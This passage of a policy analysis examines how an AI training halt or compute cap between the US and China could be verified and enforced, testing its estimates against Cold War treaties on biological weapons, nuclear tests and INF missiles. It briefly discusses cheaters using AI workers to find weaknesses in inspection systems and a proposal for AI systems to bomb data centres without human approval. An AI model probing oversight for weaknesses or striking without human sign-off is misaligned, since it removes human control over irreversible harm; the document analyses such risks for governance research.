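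### Speed, nerve and the cost of destruction

Davidson of Forethought doubts that the threat would work. With the compute overhang he expects under Plan A, inspectors who needed several days to detect an explosion in AI capabilities might be too late. Even if they caught it halfway through, the cheater could already have copied its weights and algorithms to safety, and would have a head start in the race to rebuild. It might also have millions of AI workers looking for weaknesses in the inspection system. Davidson suggests that AI models everywhere should have safeguards against doing such work, though he admits that people need to study the same weaknesses to fix them.

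Destruction could also be too slow. A cheater might secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, disrupt the other side's forces and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson proposes forbidding each country from keeping military forces near its own data centres. Enforcement would be harder with a third power. If some of Europe's data centres were within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones within China's reach, and China and Europe could break the agreement together.

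Davidson worries most that the injured country would be unwilling to respond. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects to be attacked in return. With data centres, that same expectation discourages the injured country from retaliating. Suppose the United States breaks the deal. China would lose its own compute if it destroyed America's, but would keep it if it raced instead. Destruction would cause a certain and immediate economic loss, and would not necessarily help China win.

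China might fall further behind the United States. Under Plan A, each country keeps some chips in cold storage, roughly as many as it had before the deal, and these would survive. By Davidson's figures, China would go from having about half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. If that is right, China would be reluctant to use a weapon that put it in that position.

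The injured side would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could replace the data centres. Plan A therefore places these in zones that the rival can also destroy, and by the late 2030s those zones would include most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia's lobbying was enough to get the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying an economy. The president may also change, and public support for a pause may fade.

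Kokotajlo agrees that the losses would be huge but regards this as an advantage. If they were small, governments would threaten destruction over tariffs, whereas losses this large would lead them to use it only to prevent something worse, such as a rival's imminent and overwhelming superiority. He concedes that a government might back down. In his example, a new American president favours faster AI, safety research has made real progress, and US companies begin training superintelligence. Other countries are uneasy but think it will probably turn out well, so they don't destroy anything. Kokotajlo considers this better than an unregulated race, because the world would have had several more years to examine the safety evidence, and the other governments would hold back only if they thought the risk tolerable.

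That defends Plan A as an improvement on having no agreement, but it doesn't show that the threat would deter cheating. A cheater need only persuade its rivals that things will probably be fine, or act while they are still debating. Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval once they detect a violation. This would remove the delay and the hesitation, but nobody could catch a mistake. If false alarms occurred once every ten years on average, the rate used earlier for illustration, such a system would have a 63 per cent chance of destroying much of two economies by accident within a decade.

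### Deciding what counts as a violation

Nuclear deterrence also has a clear trigger. In an online exchange with a member of the AI Futures Project, a critic of Plan A pointed out that radar stations can detect a missile launch, and that each side knows the other can detect it. He asked readers to imagine that the only warning came from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. Nobody would rely on such a panel to deter a nuclear attack, but there may be no better warning of a dangerous advance in AI.

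The critic also objected that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators want it banned. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree. The critic asked whether the plan was to have regular standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

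Another danger is that governments would use the power to destroy AI chips for other purposes. If China's economy depended less on these chips than America's, China might gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' chips even though nobody had cheated. Either government might also fear an unstable leader on the other side. The critic expected officials to foresee these risks and refuse to sign.

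The project's member replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. He thought openness plus the threat of destruction would still be better than the present situation, even if governments had to deal with each dispute as it arose. In the interview, Kokotajlo adds that most disputes wouldn't justify destruction, and that governments would use tariffs and ordinary diplomacy instead. Under Plan A, logs from the research clusters would appear online in real time, so rival companies and foreign scientists could challenge a regulator's judgement at once. Kokotajlo still worries most about regulators making poor decisions.

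Public logs would make it faster to discover a suspicious run, but experts could still disagree about whether it was dangerous. A strict halt or a cap on the number of chips avoids most of that disagreement. Plan A's limits on capability and algorithms are the hardest to enforce quickly. Roberts observes that it is easier to argue about evidence than to join in punishing someone, so other governments may use any doubt as an excuse not to act.

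### How quickly the honest side can restart

If the injured side would respond to a violation by resuming training, the design of the agreement largely determines how long this takes. Under a cap, it already has staff, code and working data centres, and only has to lift a limit. After a long halt, it has to reassemble research teams and either take chips back from customers or install chips from storage. If the parties have dismantled their chips and factories, it has to rebuild the factories and make new chips before it can train.

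In the table below, the breakout times come from the earlier examples and the restart times are invented.

| Design | Cheater's breakout time | Honest side's restart time | Response window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 5 months | 1 week | Almost 5 months |
| Halt, chips in storage | 15 months | 2 months | 13 months |
| Halt, chips and factories dismantled | 35 months | 36 months | None |
| The same, with a small reserve of chips | 35 months | 3 months | 32 months |
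| Halt, limits built into every chip | 15 months | 8 months | 7 months |

In the third row, the cheater has hidden some chips and the honest side has kept none, which is the same danger that nuclear theorists saw in giving up the ability to rebuild. But a small project is slow, so the honest side can compete without restoring its whole industry. If each side keeps a reserve as large as the hidden stock, a cheater that uses both its reserve and its hidden chips has twice as many chips as its rival. It moves about 41 per cent faster, assuming that speed is proportional to the square root of compute. If each reserve is four times as large as the hidden stock, the cheater's speed advantage falls to 12 per cent. For a hidden project of 500,000 H100-equivalents, that would mean a reserve of 2 million on each side, about 1 per cent of the world's expected total in 2029.

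The reserve's location matters as much as its size. Under Plan A, a cheater could stop sending codes to its rival's chips as soon as its own breakout began, or destroy the data centres within its reach. Davidson expects a competent cheater to prepare for this. The injured side could then restart only with the chips in cold storage, so those chips need to be on its own territory and have no switch that another country controls.

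### Limits that nobody can drop at once

Restart speed is also why Aarne and Petrie prefer chips that report forbidden training to chips that refuse to run it. A government can abandon a reporting agreement in a day, but its rival can do so just as quickly, so the first to defect gains little.

Built-in limits remove that symmetry, because only the cheater has learned to unlock its chips. If chips need regular approval from several governments to keep working, the cheater might also be able to shut down everyone else's by refusing approval.

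In Aarne and Petrie's example, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning stays below 74 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance starts at 50 per cent and rises by 4 points for every month in which only the defector can train. If its rival can restart training in two months, the chance reaches only 58 per cent. If the rival needs eight months to unlock its chips, it reaches 82 per cent, and the agreement is no longer stable.

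Aarne and Petrie allow one exception. If a government could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, its rival's freedom to restart would be worthless, and limits that physically prevent a sudden dash would be safer. They considered this implausible in April 2025. On Davidson's figures for Plan A, an explosion in capabilities could take a day or less by 2040. If so, the ability to drop the limits at once would protect the honest side in the early years of such an agreement, but by the end it would help a cheater more than the honest side.

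## Testing the estimates against past treaties

Most of the payoffs and response windows so far are invented, so this section compares them with how governments have behaved. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban some weapons and to limit others by number or size. Both kinds of agreement led to accusations of cheating, some of which were false.

### A total ban without inspectors

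In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, and by 1972 it had destroyed its stockpile. Britain proposed an international ban, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014), the United States and the Soviet Union then agreed on a text that dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons.

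At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. The programme eventually included 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, many of them run by Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise. Seven or eight plants were ready to start producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Other countries didn't know about this capacity for rapid breakout.

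*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives the best account of what Soviet planners hoped to gain. It relies on interviews with former weapons scientists because the official records are still secret. The Soviet General Staff believed the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons. Spreading plague or smallpox among the survivors of a nuclear war could slow America's recovery, and biological weapons might also offset China's much larger population. Secrecy was part of the attraction, because a country can't prepare defences against a weapon it doesn't know about.

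The programme achieved less than this. Leitenberg found that its bombers and sprayers could reach Europe, China and Alaska, but not the rest of the continental United States. In 1990 the stockpile still consisted of older strains, none of them genetically modified.

Western governments had suspected a violation since 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Conclusive evidence came only in 1989, when the director of a Soviet weapons institute defected to Britain. The United States and Britain protested in March 1990, and their leaders and senior officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times over the next year or so. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo records show that he knew about it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (History News Network, 2010) describes documents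 that show the Soviet leadership debating the cover-up as the protests came in.

President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, and Russia promised to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors. Talks on the visits collapsed in 1996, and the laboratories stayed closed. Under Vladimir Putin, the Russian government went back to denying that the Soviet Union had ever had an offensive programme.

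The defection came about 175 months after the treaty took effect. One conclusive finding in that time gives a monitoring rate of about 0.006 a month, compared with the 0.039 required for the illustrative halt. At 0.006 a month, inspectors would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding a violation within 18 months. This estimate is rough because it comes from a single case, and the finding depended on one man's decision to leave.

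The United States never resumed its own programme in response. It still had nuclear weapons, and it had given up biological ones partly because it saw little military use for them. Its payoff from complying while the other side cheated (S) was probably not much below its payoff from mutual compliance (C). A government that had halted AI training while its rival continued might have much more to lose.

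### Whether the American halt invited the violation

The Soviet Union expanded its programme after the United States stopped its own, but the Soviet programme dated from 1928, and the evidence about the decision to enlarge it suggests motives other than the American halt. The case therefore gives only limited support to the view that a rival's halt makes cheating more attractive.

Zilinskas identifies six factors behind the decision:

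- The existing programme gave supporters of expansion an institutional base.
- A large civilian biotechnology industry could provide cover.
- Leading scientists wanted money for genetic engineering.
- The armed forces habitually acquired new Western technologies.
- Military planners thought the balance of power favoured the United States.
- The programme could probably be kept secret.

The American halt isn't on the list. Scientists played an especially important role. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because the state had suppressed genetics for decades, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted to catch up. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the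 programme's most influential advocate.

Ovchinnikov probably argued that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make new weapons. Some Soviet defence officials thought biological weapons were ineffective and unnecessary, and Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the biological programme, probably countered that the Americans had only moved their work to private companies and universities. If so, the Soviet debate over whether to stop or expand the programme depended partly on whether officials believed the American halt was real.

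It is harder to establish who in the Soviet Union really doubted that the United States had ended its biological weapons programme. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the programme was continuing. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons facilities that were being converted to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. But Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the programme had ended, even if they didn't tell everyone below them.

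American agencies had also encouraged this disbelief. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. White House and CIA officials learned of the operation in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not influence the decision to violate the treaty. However, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that, according to the history he wrote with Zilinskas, false belief in an American programme may have driven an expansion of Soviet anthrax work.

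These two explanations imply different remedies. Leaders who believed the Americans had stopped were choosing between the cheating payoff (T) and the compliance payoff (C), and only a higher risk of detection would have deterred them. Thorough inspections of American laboratories might have reassured leaders who thought the Americans were still cheating, because they were choosing between a race (R) and being left behind (S). The leadership may well have included both groups.

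The American halt may have made cheating more valuable, because a secret weapon is more useful against an unprepared enemy and Zilinskas thinks NATO countries would have been poorly prepared. But the treaty provided for no inspections, so the chance of timely detection was close to zero, and even a slight advantage would have been enough to make cheating worthwhile. We therefore can't infer from this case how much the halt added to that advantage.

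### Counting inspections for a nuclear test ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how critics of this moratorium devised elaborate theories of how countries might test in secret. But the Soviet Union resumed testing openly, on 1 September 1961. The United States began underground tests about two weeks later but waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere.

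Governments could detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere from outside a country, but underground tests were difficult to distinguish from earthquakes. Negotiators therefore discussed how many suspicious tremors inspectors could investigate on site each year. For some time the United States wanted 20 inspections, based on sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. By the end of 1962, American officials thought 8 to 10 would be enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. Khrushchev would accept only 2 or 3. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", an example of the trade-off between transparency and security described earlier.

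The figure of 20 implies about 100 unidentified tremors a year. The table compares the three inspections Khrushchev offered in early 1963 with the seven the United States wanted, assuming inspectors chose tremors at random.

| Secret tests among 100 tremors | Chance that 3 inspections find at least one | Chance that 7 find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 7% |
| 10 | 27% | 53% |

Real inspectors would do better than this because they would visit the most suspicious tremors first. Still, the quotas could deter a long series of tests much more easily than a single test. A covert AI project may resemble the single test, because one successful training run can be enough.

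The State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* records that the Soviet negotiator denied that the number of inspections had any scientific basis. His view had some merit, since Daley regards both sides' numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

In a *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* (1963), Wiesner sought a compromise based on where Soviet earthquakes occurred. About three quarters were in Kamchatka and the Kurile Islands, remote regions with few military secrets. He proposed 15 inspections over five years for the whole Soviet Union, plus 10 for the Kuriles alone. Inspectors could use up to seven in any one year, so the Soviet Union could not safely assume that one year with few inspections would be followed by another. The annual limit also addressed a Soviet objection that the Americans might use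 all their inspections at once and then break the treaty.

The plan failed. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks. The three governments instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests, which would have required inspectors to police, stayed legal and became routine. An AI agreement negotiated in the same way might forbid only training runs large enough to detect from outside, which would make it a loose cap.

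### Measuring 150 kilotons

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. This account of the dispute that followed draws mainly on *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993). An American arms control official had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. The defence secretary then insisted on at least 150, a limit that would have little effect on American weapons development.

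The limit took effect in 1976, which gave both countries almost two years to test larger weapons first, so a violator would have gained little at the start. The Nixon and Ford administrations also thought that one slightly oversized test wouldn't matter much and that a series of them would be noticed. The treaty allowed for one or two slight, accidental excesses a year under what officials called the "whoops" clause.

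Seismologists could easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion anywhere in the world. The difficulty was measuring it. They recorded the strength of the seismic waves, called the magnitude, and converted it to an explosive yield with a formula based on past tests:

M = A + B log Y + bias correction

Here M is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants. The bias correction allows for differences in geology. Hot rock deep beneath the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, while the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries them well. The same bomb therefore produces a stronger signal in Kazakhstan, so a formula based on Nevada tests will overestimate its yield there.

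American scientists had known about this problem since 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons. After the limit took effect, the US Air Force reported Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific advisers agreed that a bias correction was necessary, but they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested because they wanted to be sure not to underestimate Soviet tests.

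Suppose the geology in Kazakhstan exaggerated yields by a factor of 3.75, as in Alaska. The correction applies to magnitude, which is on a logarithmic scale, so half the correction divides the estimated yield by only the square root of 3.75. A legal test of 150 kilotons would still appear to be about 290 kilotons.

The measurements also contained random errors. Officials described the method as accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The table shows how often an estimate would exceed the limit if the bias correction were right, both for this method and for a more accurate one with a factor of 1.3.

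| True yield | Chance of an estimate above 150 kilotons (factor of 2) | Chance with a factor of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilotons | 13% | Under 1% |
| 120 kilotons | 26% | 5% |
| 150 kilotons | 50% | 50% |
| 200 kilotons | 79% | 98% |
| 300 kilotons | 98% | Almost certain |

With either method, a country that tests exactly at the limit will appear to break it half the time. With the less accurate method, an inspector who wants no more than a 2.5 per cent chance of falsely accusing such a country has to ignore any estimate below 300 kilotons. A 200-kiloton test would then raise an alarm only about 13 per cent of the time.

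Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really be 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of appearing to be 150 or below, and an equal chance of appearing to be more than 600, so a violator couldn't count on the error being in its favor.

From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) also argued that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty and that nobody could properly verify compliance. Many seismologists disagreed. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blamed the accusations on a failure to account for the geology. Van der Vink and Paine found that, with the best bias correction, all the Soviet tests were consistent with yields of 150 kilotons or less.

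Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalls that American government agencies also split, three to three, in 1987 over whether the Soviet Union had probably violated the limit. President Reagan sided with those who thought it had. Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department, believes the process was politicised to relieve pressure on the United States to join the complete test ban that Gorbachev wanted.

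Better data could have settled the matter years earlier. The treaty required both countries to exchange yields from past tests after ratification, which would have let each calibrate its formula for the other's test site. But the US Senate didn't ratify the treaty, partly because some senators thought the measurements were too uncertain, so the countries didn't exchange the data until 1988. Scientists could also have combined different kinds of seismic waves. If each kind is accurate to within a factor of two and their errors are independent, combining two gives an estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.6, and combining three, a factor of 1.5.

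The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, in which a cable buried near the bomb measures how fast the shock wave spreads. In a joint experiment in 1988, CORRTEX measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently above the limit. The State Department said the test was legal, and the Soviet news agency reported that Soviet seismic instruments had measured it at 140 kilotons. The US government dropped the charge of "likely" violations in 1990, and the treaty was ratified that December. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the joint experiments made ratification possible.

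A complete ban on nuclear tests would have avoided arguments about yield, because any explosion would have been illegal. But inspectors would then have had to find very small tests. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that every seismic network has some level below which it can't monitor with confidence. Smaller explosions are easier to hide and harder to tell apart from earthquakes and mining blasts. A training halt would likewise require inspectors to find smaller violations than a compute cap would, though a cap would require them to measure larger activities accurately.

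### Missiles: banning a class or limiting a number

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. The SALT agreements of the 1970s (from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) and the START treaty of 1991 limited the number of longer-range weapons rather than banning them.

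A ban on a class of missiles can be easier to inspect than a limit on their number. After the INF deadline, any banned missile that inspectors found was evidence of a violation. Under a numerical limit, a missile may be permitted, so inspectors have to count the whole force without missing or double-counting any. The SALT agreements simplified the count by limiting mainly launchers, such as missile silos and submarine tubes, which satellites could count. START also limited warheads, so inspectors had to visit bases and check how many were on individual missiles.

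Even with a total ban, inspectors missed some missiles. Hafemeister recounts that in 1990 East Germany announced it was destroying its SS-23s, a Soviet missile covered by the INF Treaty. Until then, the United States hadn't known that any were in Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union had supplied 72 to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and said it had done so before the treaty took effect. It had destroyed 1,846 missiles of its own, so the 72 were just under 4 per cent of the combined total. The US government accused the Soviet Union of negotiating in bad faith, but American negotiators had avoided asking about such transfers, partly because West Germany had missiles it controlled jointly with the United States.

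The other early INF violations were minor. Soviet officials made mistakes in their declarations, moved missiles in ways the treaty forbade and, for ten days in 1990, refused to let Americans X-ray missiles leaving a factory. The two sides resolved most of these problems through discussion, as the managerial school of treaty compliance would expect. In response, negotiators wrote much more detailed rules for START, which grew to 280 pages.

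Numerical limits produced violations too. The second SALT agreement allowed each side only one new type of land-based long-range missile, and the US government concluded that the Soviet SS-25 was an illegal second type. The dispute was over whether the missile was new, not how many there were. A compute cap could cause similar disputes over whether a training run counts as a new model or an update of an old one.

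### The violation that ended the INF Treaty

Russia probably began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in secret by the mid-2000s. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) describes how, according to American intelligence, Russia disguised the tests. Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia denied that the missile could fly that far.

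The response was slow.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By the mid-2000s | Russia probably begins secret development |
| 2008 | The United States identifies suspicious activity |
| 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia |
| December 2016 | Russia apparently deploys the missile |
| December 2017 | The United States announces sanctions and research on a missile of its own |
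| August 2019 | The United States withdraws from the treaty |

The United States withdrew eleven years after its first suspicions and more than two years after the missile's deployment. American officials said they had raised the issue with Russia more than thirty times (The Moscow Times, 2019). The NATO allies first declared in July 2018 that Russia appeared to be violating the treaty, four years after the public accusation (NATO, 2019).

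One reason for the delay is that the violation seemed tolerable. In 2017 the US defence secretary, Jim Mattis, said that it would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", although he considered it a threat to American forces and allies. The United States still hoped that Russia would return to compliance, and could build similar missiles if Russia didn't. When the United States withdrew from the treaty, both countries were free to build them. Iklé expected this kind of restorative response to deter very little.

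In hearings on the INF Treaty, the American negotiator Paul Nitze defined effective verification as detecting any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". By that standard, the American performance was adequate only if Mattis was right about the missile's importance. If a covert AI project could gain a decisive lead in 35 months, the longest breakout time in the earlier examples, a response that took eleven years would come far too late.

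### What the record can and cannot show

The two most serious violations were of total bans, but neither treaty had inspections at the time. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had them, and Russia probably developed its banned missile after INF inspections ended. While INF inspections continued, the known violations were mostly small. This suggests that inspections may matter more than whether an agreement is a ban or a numerical limit, though three cases are too few to separate the two effects.

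Governments also choose which treaties to sign, so good compliance may mean only that a treaty required little, as Downs and colleagues argued. The 150-kiloton limit let the United States continue most of its weapons development, and the 1963 treaty left underground testing legal. The record contains no example of either government accepting a comprehensive test ban with as many inspections as the Americans originally wanted. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that selection can also work the other way, because a government that plans to cheat may be happy to sign a treaty without inspectors.

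Undetected violations are missing from the record, which makes it hard to compare cheating on bans with cheating on numerical limits. The Soviet biological programme might have stayed secret for years longer without a defector, and East Germany revealed its SS-23s itself. Suppose that governments cheat ten times on each kind of agreement, but inspectors discover eight violations of the bans and only four of the limits, because excesses are harder to prove. Historians would then conclude that bans attract twice as much cheating. False accusations have the opposite effect and make limits look worse. Without the later corrections, the 150-kiloton limit would look like one of the most violated agreements of the Cold War.

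Most of this evidence also concerns Washington and Moscow, whereas the AI proposals depend mainly on Washington and Beijing. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) draws on past cooperation between the two countries to examine how they might verify AI commitments. It finds that the available methods vary in maturity and that the two countries would need to develop and test them together.

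AI chips have many ordinary uses, so finding a data centre is only weak evidence of a violation, whereas finding an intermediate-range missile is strong evidence because it has no commercial use. Nuclear explosives had a few civilian uses, such as excavation, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed a second treaty in 1976 to prevent either from disguising weapons tests as engineering projects. Biotechnology is a closer comparison, because the Soviet organisation Biopreparat could hide weapons research behind a civilian industry, although large data centres are easier to find than biological laboratories.

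The greatest difference between AI and the weapons covered by past treaties may be the pace of change. Russia took about a decade to develop and deploy the 9M729, and almost twenty years after the Soviet Union decided to expand its biological programme, its stockpile still contained no genetically modified strains. The measurements used in nuclear treaties also stay meaningful for longer. A kiloton is the same amount of explosive power as it was in 1974, whereas a fixed compute threshold allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Governments that took a decade to settle a dispute over nuclear yields could still apply the answer to the next test, but after a dispute that long over training compute, the threshold might no longer be useful.
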